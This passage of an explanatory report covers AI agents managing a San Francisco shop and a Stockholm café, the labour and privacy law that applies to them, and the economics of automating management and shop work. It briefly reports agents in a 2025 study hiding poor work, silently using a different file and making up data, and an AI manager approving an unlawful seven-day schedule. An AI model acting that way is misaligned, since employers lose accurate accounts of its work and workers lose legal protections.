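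The directive wouldn't protect Mona's baristas even if Sweden had adopted all of it. It covers platforms, meaning services such as food delivery that consist of organising people's work and that customers request at least partly through a website or an app. A café that sells coffee over a counter is not a platform, however much of its management is automated.

RentAHuman fits the definition much better, and the directive covers work done in the EU wherever the platform is based. But the definition also requires the platform to use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. The drafters had companies like Uber in mind, which use their own software to assign and evaluate work. On RentAHuman, the client's AI agent does much of this, so the company could argue that it doesn't manage anyone. A court might reject that argument because RentAHuman runs the search, the escrow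 and the listings, but a tasker in Vilnius can't be sure of that.

### Pay

Luna's clerks earn $22 to $24 an hour, above the federal minimum of $7.25 and San Francisco's minimum of more than $19. Sweden has no statutory minimum wage, and unions and employers set pay in collective agreements. It is unclear from the coverage whether the café has signed one.

American employers must also pay for work they didn't plan but allowed to happen. Federal regulations make it "the duty of the management" to stop work it doesn't want, which requires a manager to notice the work. A question sent to a clerk at midnight is a request for work, and California's Supreme Court held in a 2018 case against Starbucks that employers must pay for even a few minutes of work if they recur regularly. California employers must repay necessary expenses too. If Luna asked clerks to pay for supplies, as Mona has asked Grzelczak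 to do, Andon Labs would owe them the money whether or not Luna remembered asking.

The gap between Felix Johnson's $24 and his two female colleagues' $22 could also matter legally. Federal and Californian law require equal pay for men and women who do similar work, unless the employer can prove a legitimate reason for the difference. Luna said Johnson had more experience, which may well be true, but a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any decision after the fact. The saved text from the day Luna set the wages would be far better evidence. Mona raises the pay of whoever asks, which is riskier still, because if men ask more often, they will earn more for the same job.

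### A month without a day off

Luna's worst legal mistake on record is probably agreeing to let an employee work every day in May, a decision Andon Labs' staff reversed. It is unclear whether the schedule would have been illegal. California entitles employees to one day of rest in seven, and an employer may not "cause" them to go without it. But in a 2017 case about the department store Nordstrom, the state's Supreme Court held that employees may choose to work the seventh day if they know they are entitled to rest and the employer stays neutral.

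The employee in San Francisco did choose, but there is no report that Luna mentioned the right to a day off. If Luna didn't, the approval looks unlawful, or at least hard to defend. If Luna had explained the right and then left the decision to the employee, the schedule might have been legal, though still a bad idea.

A seven-day week would also have been expensive, and the shop had few customers to justify even a normal week's wages. If the employee earned $24 an hour and worked eight hours a day, a five-day week would cost $960. In a seven-day week, California requires time and a half for the other 16 hours, which would add $576 and bring the total to $1,536.

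The answer would be different elsewhere. U.S. federal law doesn't limit an adult's hours as long as the employer pays overtime. Illinois requires 24 hours of rest in every seven consecutive days unless the state grants a permit. Sweden's Working Hours Act requires 36 hours of continuous rest in each seven-day period. Unions can agree to some exceptions, but an individual barista who wants the extra money can't, so the same approval would have been illegal in Stockholm. An AI manager that runs shops in several places needs the right limits for each, preferably built into the scheduling program.

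The Swedish act also requires 11 hours of continuous rest in every 24. A barista who finishes at 6 p.m. and starts again at 8 a.m. has 14 hours off. If the barista answers a message from Mona at midnight and that counts as work, the reply splits the rest into periods of six and eight hours, both too short. It is unclear whether such a short reply would count. Sweden has no general statutory right to ignore the boss after work. The European Commission is consulting unions and employers about a right to disconnect, according to its *Future of Work in Europe*.

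Swedish employees also have a right to at least 25 days of holiday a year, usually including four weeks in a row in summer. The employer has to plan for this, so it could be breaking the law if the baristas didn't get their days because Mona forgot their leave requests.

### What did the Swedish inspectors check?

Lukas Petersson said in June that the café had drawn the attention of Sweden's labour protection authorities and had passed an inspection, according to Lichtenberg. This seems to be the only public account, and it gives no date for the inspection. Neither the company nor the authorities appear to have published anything about what the inspectors examined. Swedish inspection records are generally open to the public, so a reporter could probably find out by requesting them.

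The Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Work environment work and inspections* describes inspections as usually covering health and safety and who is responsible for them. The authority also supervises compliance with the Working Hours Act. An ordinary visit to a café might cover hot equipment, heavy boxes, staffing and written risk assessments. The inspectors may have read Mona's late-night messages, or they may have checked only the equipment. Even a thorough inspection wouldn't have covered discrimination in hiring or the use of personal data, which other authorities handle. Petersson's statement may well be true, but it is weak evidence that Sweden's authorities have approved of AI managers.

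Swedish safety rules are written for human managers. An employer may assign safety tasks to managers, supervisors or other employees who have enough authority, resources and knowledge. Mona is not an employee and can't take on this responsibility, so it has to stay with a person at the operating company. That person would need to hear about plans such as Mona's event for 150 people. This would be hard for the Andon Labs employee who lives nearby, because they reportedly rarely come in.

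The OECD's incident database is unclear about whether the café has broken any rules. Its entry, *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns*, includes two AI-written statements, one that no direct harm has occurred and another that Mona's management has directly violated labour rights.

### Monitoring

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main privacy law, requires employers that monitor their staff to have a legitimate reason, tell staff what they collect and collect no more than they need. Workers' consent usually isn't enough to justify monitoring, because they can't easily refuse their boss. If Mona checked security images for phone use and then rewrote the handbook, as Luna did, the café would have to show that it had a reason beyond preventing theft or keeping people safe, and that it had told the baristas the images would be used this way.

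The AI Act has banned most systems that infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices since February 2025. The Commission's guidance doesn't extend the ban to written text, so Mona may infer from a Slack message that a barista is upset, which a language model can hardly avoid doing. But an operator would risk breaking the ban by having the system analyse the barista's tone on the phone. The Platform Work Directive goes further and forbids platforms to process any data on a worker's emotional or psychological state.

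American law leaves employers much freer to watch the shop floor, but they may not spy on workers who are trying to organise a union. An AI manager that reads every message could easily do this by accident. Suppose two clerks discuss joining a union in a chat that Luna can see, and Luna reports it to Andon Labs as a staffing risk. A human manager might have been trained in what not to do with such information. Luna isn't a supervisor under the federal labour statute, which defines one as an "individual" with the power to hire, discipline or direct others, but the company would probably still be legally responsible for what its software did.

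### Rejections and dismissals

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, companies may not let an algorithm alone make decisions that significantly affect someone's life (summarised in Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*). Exceptions include cases where the person explicitly consents or the decision is necessary for a contract. Even then, the person can usually demand that a human look at the case.

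Uber received the largest penalty under this rule. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €824,990,000 because its software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has ended the practices but appealed. In Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a spokesperson said the company's policies include human reviews.

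Luna's dismissal of the clerk in San Francisco would pass Article 22 because people at Andon Labs clearly made the decision. The Dutch regulator has drafted a test for meaningful human involvement, and approving decisions as a formality fails it, according to Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. A person who approved hundreds of dismissals a week without reading them would fail that test. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an AI manager's recommendation could count as the decision if the person above it nearly always agreed.

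Mona's hiring looks more doubtful than Luna's dismissal. If Mona handled it all without people, as Lichtenberg reported, software alone may have rejected some applicants, and the GDPR's preamble lists online recruiting without human involvement as an example of the decisions Article 22 addresses. The operating company could argue that automated screening was necessary for the contract, but that would be easier to argue with 5,000 applications than with the number a small café attracts. Nobody seems to have complained, perhaps because rejected applicants rarely learn whether a person or software rejected them.

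The Platform Work Directive is simpler. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker, and the people who review automated decisions must have the training and authority to overturn them, without being punished for doing so. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, where the directive doesn't apply, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared, according to Simet and Bacciarelli, which is a good argument for having a person review deactivations before they take effect.

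Sweden's ordinary dismissal law may be a bigger obstacle for an AI manager than any of the rules on algorithms. An employer needs objective grounds to dismiss someone, and it generally can't do so solely for conduct it has known about for more than two months. Suppose a barista tells Mona about a serious lapse in March, the message drops out of Mona's context window, and a person finds it in the records in July. The company would probably count as having known since March, because the barista told the manager it appointed, and it would then generally be too late to dismiss anyone solely for that lapse.

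In California, an employer can dismiss most workers without giving a reason, as long as the reason isn't an illegal one. All unpaid wages are due immediately on dismissal, so an AI manager that dismissed someone on the spot would need a person ready to pay them. Colorado's new law is due to require notices and human review for some adverse decisions. Illinois requires notice when employers use AI in discipline or dismissal, but doesn't require a person to make the decision.

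### What unions and employers want

California's unions have tried to get such a rule. In 2025 the legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. Business groups led by the state's Chamber of Commerce objected to the cost. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, mainly because its notice requirements would also have covered harmless tools. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, introduced SB 947 in 2026, which focuses on human checks before discipline and dismissal. Neither bill was in force in December 2026.

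Newsom was right about the notices, because workers who receive one for every scheduling program will soon stop reading them, including the important one. But his objection doesn't apply to the rule on dismissals, which would have put almost no burden on a shop like Andon Market. Andon Labs had people review its only dismissal even though no law required it.

In Europe, the main trade union confederation wants a law on algorithmic management that covers every workplace, and the European Parliament called for one in December 2025. BusinessEurope, the main employers' group, replies that the GDPR and the AI Act already cover the subject. There is a good deal of overlap, but a courier in Estonia now has a clear right to have a human decide on dismissal, while a barista with an AI manager has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and its exceptions. The barista's weaker protection seems hard to justify,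 since Mona controls more of a barista's working life than a delivery app does of a courier's.

Unions also warn that some countries will use the new platform laws to weaken existing protections, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Human Rights Watch also wants governments to ratify a new International Labour Organization treaty on platform work, which would set minimum standards outside Europe.

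Swedish unions and employers settle much of working life between themselves, so they could act without waiting for legislators. *Ett nödstopp för AI skulle stärka svenska modellen*, an October column in the Swedish labour-market magazine Arbetsvärlden, urges them to agree on an "emergency stop" for AI at work in the coming round of bargaining. Swedish safety representatives can already halt work that puts someone in immediate and serious danger. Mona's midnight messages about oat milk wouldn't meet that threshold, but a collective agreement could let the baristas' representative switch Mona off until someone at the company had fixed the problem.

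## How does this change the division of labour between people and AI?

At the shop and the café, an AI agent does most of the planning and people do most of the physical work. Economists disagree about whether this division would raise or lower these workers' pay. An AI manager alone probably can't save a small café much labour, because management is only a small part of the work. Robots that could make coffee and stock shelves would change much more, but in late 2026 robots were still failing at some fairly basic shop tasks.

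### Who does each task?

Economists usually study automation with task models, which treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A café manager, for example, writes rotas, orders milk, interviews applicants and lets in the delivery driver. In these models, the employer assigns each task to a person or a machine, whichever costs less, so a machine can take over part of a job while a person keeps the rest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) traces this approach to a 2003 paper by David Autor and colleagues, who argued that computers take over routine tasks, those that follow explicit rules.

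*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) uses a simple cost comparison. If α units of computing power can do the same work as one hour of a person's time, the machine is cheaper when α times the price of a unit is less than the hourly wage. If no machine can do the task, α is infinite. The comparison should also include the cost of mistakes, such as 6,000 napkins, and of somebody's time to check for them.

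Automation has two opposite effects on wages. It takes over tasks people used to do, which lowers demand for their work. It also makes the business cheaper to run, so the business may expand and need more people for the tasks machines can't do.

The second effect can be large because many tasks are useless without each other. A café with perfect milk orders still can't sell more coffee than its baristas can make. Making coffee is then a bottleneck, a task that limits the output of the whole business however much the other tasks improve.

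### A café with 24 hours of work

Suppose a café needs 21 hours of service and 3 hours of management a day. An AI manager that took over all the management would save 3 of the 24 hours, or 12.5%, before its running costs. A more capable model couldn't increase this saving, because the other 21 hours go on making drinks, serving customers and cleaning.

| Arrangement | Hours of human work a day | Saving |
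|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 24 | None |
| AI manager without supervision | 21 | 12.5% |
| AI manager with an hour of human supervision | 22 | 8.3% |
| The same, if its mistakes add 10% to the service work | 24.1 | Slightly negative |
| Human manager, with machines doing a quarter of the service work | 18.75 | 21.9% |

An AI manager whose mistakes take up two hours of the baristas' time each day therefore saves almost no working time. This may well be true of Mona, but nobody has published how long its staff spend dealing with surplus tomatoes. A machine that did just a seventh of the service work, as dishwashers may already have roughly done, would save as many hours as an AI manager that made no mistakes.

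The saving in money would be somewhat larger, since managers usually earn more. If a barista costs $25 an hour and a manager $40, the daily wage bill is $645, and management accounts for $120 of it. An AI manager that cost $30 a day to run would save $90, or 14% of the bill.

These figures don't include sales. An AI manager that came up with a sandwich people crossed the city to buy would be worth far more than three hours of wages, though neither Luna nor Mona has shown much ability to do this. In many small cafés, the owner also manages the business in the evening for no extra pay. Automating that work wouldn't reduce the wage bill, but the owner might use the time to open a second café, which would need another 21 hours of service a day.

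### Why the remaining tasks might gain value

The most hopeful prediction for baristas comes from Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, in which one failed step can ruin the whole product. The model is named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. In a 2015 passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), Autor concluded that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. For example, a barista's well-made coffee is worth more if the café reliably orders cups.

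*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds that a worker who loses one task can spend more time on the others. In its model, output is the quality of each task multiplied together. Suppose the owner of a kiosk works alone, spends two hours a day on each of four tasks, and does each with a quality equal to the hours spent on it. Output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16. Then a machine takes over the ordering and does it half as well, with a quality of 1. The owner now has about 2.67 hours for each of the other three tasks, and output rises to 1 × 2.67 × 2.67 × 2.67, or about 19, even though the machine is worse than the owner at ordering.

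Gans and Goldfarb therefore expect many forecasts of displacement to be too high, because the forecasters add up the tasks in a job that AI can do and ignore how those tasks affect each other. But the example only works if the person who no longer has to do the ordering is also the one who gains the time. If a café has a separate manager, automating the manager's work frees no time for the baristas. Even if the baristas' work became more valuable, they might not earn more, because their pay depends partly on how many other people could do the job. If baristas are easy to find, the owner will probably keep most of the gain.

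Multiplication can also make things worse. On days when Mona missed the bakeries' deadlines, the baristas' skill at making sandwiches was worth nothing.

The order of tasks also affects which ones are worth automating. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) presents a model in which automating a step is more worthwhile if AI can also do the steps next to it, because the work then doesn't have to go back to a person. Ordering bread, checking the invoice and updating the accounts form such a chain. Booking a delivery extends it only a little, because a person has to open the door when the delivery arrives.

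### Why wages might fall

Managers who lose their jobs will need to find other work. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) considers a future in which AI lowers pay for office work so much relative to manual work that office workers look for manual jobs. In that case, it recommends taxing AI and subsidising manual labour.

If every café were like the invented one and dropped its 3 hours of management, and all the managers looked for work as baristas, the supply of service labour would rise by a seventh. If employers wanted 1% more hours of service for each 1% fall in the wage, the wage would have to fall by about 12.5% before everybody had work. If demand were twice as responsive, a fall of 6% or 7% would be enough. Minimum wages and collective agreements would prevent some of this fall but leave some people out of work.

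The prediction assumes that the managers have no better options and that cheaper cafés don't attract many more customers. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that AI raises output per worker in every version of its model, but that wages rise only if AI and people complement each other, and fall if AI replaces people. So staff can't tell whether to expect a pay rise just from learning that AI has made their business more productive.

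Falling wages would slow automation, because the employer saves only the difference between the wage and the cost of the machine. If a machine costs $15 an hour, replacing a $25 worker saves $10, but replacing a $20 worker saves $5. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that firms would still automate too much, because each one ignores the sales that other firms lose when its former workers have less to spend.

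Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, considers the extreme case, assuming that AI can eventually do all work, including physical work, and that computing power grows without bound. Nobody could then earn more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work. Some work that may not be essential for growth, such as hospitality, might still be done only by people, because so many would want those jobs that wages would be too low for automation to be worthwhile.

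In this model, average wages end up above today's level, even though labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Someone earning the average wage could still buy what they can buy now, but the owners of computers could outbid them for a flat in Stockholm. The model describes a distant limit, so it is little help in predicting a barista's pay in 2030.

### Checking as the scarce work

Catalini and colleagues expect people's capacity to check AI's work to become scarce. The cost of having AI do a task keeps falling with the cost of computing, but checking the result takes human time and experience, which get cheaper slowly if at all. AI agents could therefore produce much more than anyone can afford to check.

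How serious this is depends on the task. Ordering milk is easy to automate and easy to check, because a barista can count the cartons. An AI manager can also choose an employee easily, but the employer may need months to find out whether it chose well. Catalini and colleagues worry most about tasks that are easy to automate but hard to check, because a firm that skips the checking saves money immediately, while the harm appears later or falls on somebody else.

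Their prediction assumes that people won't learn to check much faster and that AI can't reliably check AI, since a second model may make the same mistakes. Andon Labs' replays provide some evidence on the second assumption. All 21 runs favoured the applicant with more than 15 previous jobs, so if that was a mistake, a second opinion from one of those models wouldn't have caught it. But about two thirds of the runs refused the employee's request to work every day in May, so a second model would probably have stopped most approvals of requests like that. Checking hours, prices and quantities will probably become easy, while reliable checks on judgements about people will probably stay scarce.

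Even if checking becomes scarce, it may not be well paid. The people who noticed the problem with Mona's 120 eggs earned a barista's wage, and about half of Waymo's remote assistants are in the Philippines. Checkers will earn a lot only if few others can do the job. Catalini and colleagues expect good returns for those who also accept liability for the result, but a barista can't afford to cover a café's losses.

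They also worry about where future checkers will come from, because people mostly learn to judge work by doing it, often in the junior jobs that AI may take first. They cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. The falls were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces people's work instead of assisting it. A café that lets an AI manager write every rota will train nobody to write one. This seems less worrying for rotas than for accounts, because a barista who works a bad rota will notice what is wrong with it.

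### AI agents that hire people for profit

Qu and colleagues raise the possibility that AI agents will own money and profit from the people they hire. They call such agents "capital owners" and worry that the agents would treat human labour as a means to their own survival and growth. This assumes that an agent earns more than it costs to run, including the cost of failed attempts, and that it can keep its money in cryptocurrency, since it can't open a bank account.

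Their evidence for such earnings is modest. In one test, AI agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. One AI agent made about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, or roughly ten cents a post. Newer models can do more, but their competitors have also improved.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a job market in which AI agents bid against each other for work. Agents that could see previous winning prices kept undercutting one another. In one set of runs, the model with the largest market share won its jobs at an average of 55% of the client's budget. The simulation had no human workers, so its results can't be used to predict wages. But they suggest that an AI agent wouldn't earn much from work that any other AI agent could do, and might earn more by controlling something harder to copy,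 such as a good location or reliable local staff.

Somebody would probably also take a share of the profit. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which copies of an AI agent share a wallet with their developer, or pay the developer part of any surplus, and they expect these to appear before fully independent agents. The developer would then be an ordinary business owner whose manager was an AI. A person paid $5 to photograph a bakery might care less about who got the profit than about whether other employers were hiring.

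### What do studies of actual work show?

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) is the best direct comparison. It compared 48 people with four AI agent set-ups on 16 computer tasks, such as checking attendance data and designing a logo. The agents finished 88% to 97% faster and cost 90% to 96% less, but they did worse work and sometimes hid this. For example, an agent that couldn't read a file it had been given might find and use a different one. Agents also made up data to produce plausible results.

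People in the study could use their own AI tools. Those who used them to help with parts of the work were 24% faster, but those who had AI do the work for them were 18% slower, largely because they had to check and fix the results. If an AI agent does a $100 job for $10, an employer can spend up to $90 on checking before losing money, and the slowdown suggests that checking can easily cost more than that.

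The study had only three people for each task and used models from 2025. A repeat with models from late 2026 would very probably show better work and less time spent on repairs. It is harder to guess whether it would show less invented data. That matters more, because a plausible false number takes longer to find than an obvious mistake.

For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations what they wanted AI to do. The workers were positive about automating 46% of 844 tasks, most often because it would free up time for more valuable work. Their approval was mild. A task counted as positive if its average score was above 3 ("moderately") on a scale from 1 to 5, and only 7% of the tasks scored 4 or more. In 45% of the occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI.

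When asked in the survey how they imagined using AI in their daily work, 28% of respondents expressed some fear or concern. Of these, 45% didn't trust AI to be accurate or capable, and 23% feared it would replace them. Grzelczak, the Stockholm barista, would presumably be among those who didn't trust AI to be accurate or capable.

The survey is better evidence of what would make workers happy than of which tasks will be automated, because employers usually decide that. Its questions were also about handing tasks to AI, which is very different from taking orders from it. A worker who would like AI to do the invoices might still object to it drawing up the rota.

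Both studies left out physical work, so they offer some evidence about the three hours of management in the invented café but none about the other 21 hours.

### Are middle managers more exposed than baristas?

Grzelczak told Brooks that workers like him were "pretty much safe" and that "middle bosses" should worry instead. He is right about which tasks AI can do. Since April, Mona has been ordering stock, writing messages and hiring people, although badly, but still can't pour coffee.

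His argument about jobs is weaker. The café never had a human middle manager for Mona to replace, and people at Andon Labs still do some of a manager's work. A manager also does many things in person, such as letting in a delivery driver, calming an angry customer or showing a new barista how to clean the machine. If AI takes over the ordering and the rota, somebody still has to do the rest, and an employer might combine those tasks with a barista's job to create a shift leader role.

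This person's pay would depend on which tasks are left. *Expertise*, a 2025 paper by Autor and Neil Thompson, predicts that pay rises if automation removes the easier parts of a job, because fewer people can do what remains. If it removes the harder parts, pay falls, but more people can get the job. A shift leader who mostly settles arguments and trains staff might be paid well, while one who mostly unlocks the door and follows the AI manager's instructions would probably earn about as much as a barista.

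Employment figures don't settle the matter yet. The study of young workers is about age and occupation, and a 22-year-old programmer is very different from a 45-year-old area manager. Useful figures would separate managers who mainly plan and report from those who mainly deal with people in the same building, and compare both groups with the staff they manage. They would also have to account for ordinary reasons for cutting managers, such as a bad year for the business.

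Baristas also have reasons to worry. If displaced managers compete for barista jobs, baristas' pay could fall even if no machine replaces them. A barista whose AI manager can't attract customers will keep the job only until the business runs out of money.

### Six robots in a Shanghai shop

From 10 a.m. on November 2, 2026, six wheeled robots with arms worked for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store that was open to the public. AgiBot, which made them, gave each a role, such as greeter, barista or cleaner, and streamed the trial live. Ren Guanghui, a vice president at the company's research centre, chose a shop because it was "real enough, and hard enough", according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026). In a small shop, a robot restocking a shelf can block another that is fetching an order.

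AgiBot reported 1,730 completed tasks: 683 greetings or other customer contacts, 369 product deliveries, 277 shelf checks or restocks, 147 coffees, 128 table cleanings and 126 hot-food orders. Testers mixed regular cola with sugar-free cola, moved the chewing gum and blocked the aisles with boxes, and the robots handled much of the disruption.

Two of the six robots failed the company's own assessment. Tech Times UK's *Even Robots Can Get Fired* (2026) reports that the cleaning robot came across an overflowing bin, left its route, then left the shop and didn't return. The robot that checked the shelves "lacked initiative" and couldn't keep up with the shop. The hot-food robot passed, although it occasionally dropped a corn cob.

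The robots that passed mostly did what a customer had just asked for, or greeted whoever came in. The failures were in jobs where the robot had to notice that something needed doing. Luna showed the same weakness in dealing with lateness. A shop with an AI manager and robots might therefore serve its customers quite well but leave full bins unemptied.

The count of tasks makes the robots look more useful than they were. *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu* (Łysoń, 2026) points out that nearly 40% of the tasks were greetings and customer service, which are hard to compare with picking up a product. Each robot averaged about 12 tasks of all kinds per hour. The coffee robot made about six cups an hour, though it may have been waiting for orders. *机器人便利店24小时营业，在真实场景中学习成长* (孙 and 游, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, makes clear that the numbers come from the company itself.

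AgiBot told Gasgoo that it had tracked how often people took over from the robots, how long the robots took to recover from problems and how much of the time they were available. Łysoń notes that AgiBot hasn't published full, independently checked figures for interventions, downtime or cost. Without those figures, it is impossible to tell whether the robots replaced any human work or only moved it out of sight.

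Other evidence suggests that the economics are still poor. Hongqi Chain, a Chinese retailer, ended its own robot shop project in July 2026 after about a year because it couldn't justify further investment. Gasgoo, citing the research firm Counterpoint, reports that makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Over 60% went to entertainment, education and data collection, while only 18%, or about 4,000, went to factories and logistics.

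Robot shipments are growing very fast, though, and robots that collect data today may help train better ones. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which automation eventually reaches every task unless tasks are close substitutes for one another, partly because investment shifts towards the tasks with the least data. Folding towels and wiping tables are two such tasks, and companies now pay people to film themselves doing chores. It seems quite plausible that within a few years a robot will be able to do most routine work in a tidy shop.

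Even then, jobs might disappear later than one would expect from the robots' skills. A convenience store with three people on a shift could replace one of them once robots reliably did a third of the work. Andon Market often has just one clerk on duty. Robots that could do 90% of that clerk's work would save no wages if somebody still had to be there for the other 10%, such as dealing with a shoplifter or fetching the cleaning robot from the street. Once robots could do everything, the whole job could disappear suddenly. Gans and Goldfarb also predict sudden changes like this, even if the machines improve smoothly.

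### Tasks that stay human for other reasons

Better robots affect only the tasks that people do because machines can't. People do other tasks because the law requires a person to do them, or because customers want a person to.

The law reserves some important acts for people, but these acts take little time. Andon Labs' founders needed perhaps an afternoon to sign a three-year lease, and reviewing one dismissal a year isn't enough work to live on. A law that required somebody to be on the premises whenever a shop sold alcohol, for example, could reserve many more hours of work for people. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect economic growth, lists rules that restrict the automation of jobs such as judge and lawyer among the obstacles it doesn't yet include. Forecasts that omit such rules may predict too much automation, though legislators can repeal these rules much faster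 than engineers can build a robot.

Customers' preferences are harder to predict. Restrepo doubts that they will protect many jobs, and asks whether parents would really keep a sick child from the best medical care because it lacked "the human touch". They probably wouldn't, but people don't choose a café the way they choose medical care. Vending machines have sold cheap coffee for decades without putting cafés out of business. This is weak evidence, because the coffee was often bad and cafés also offer somewhere to sit. A better test would be a robot café selling coffee for $3.50 next to a human café selling equally good coffee for $5. If the human café stayed busy after the novelty of the robots wore off, its baristas' jobs wouldn't depend on robots being worse at the work.

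Customers can also prefer the machine. Some people went to Mona's café because an AI ran it, and someone making an embarrassing purchase may prefer a robot at the till. Customers who prefer human workers can protect only the work they see. Many might pay extra for a barista who remembers their name, but hardly anyone would do so to have a human manager order the napkins.
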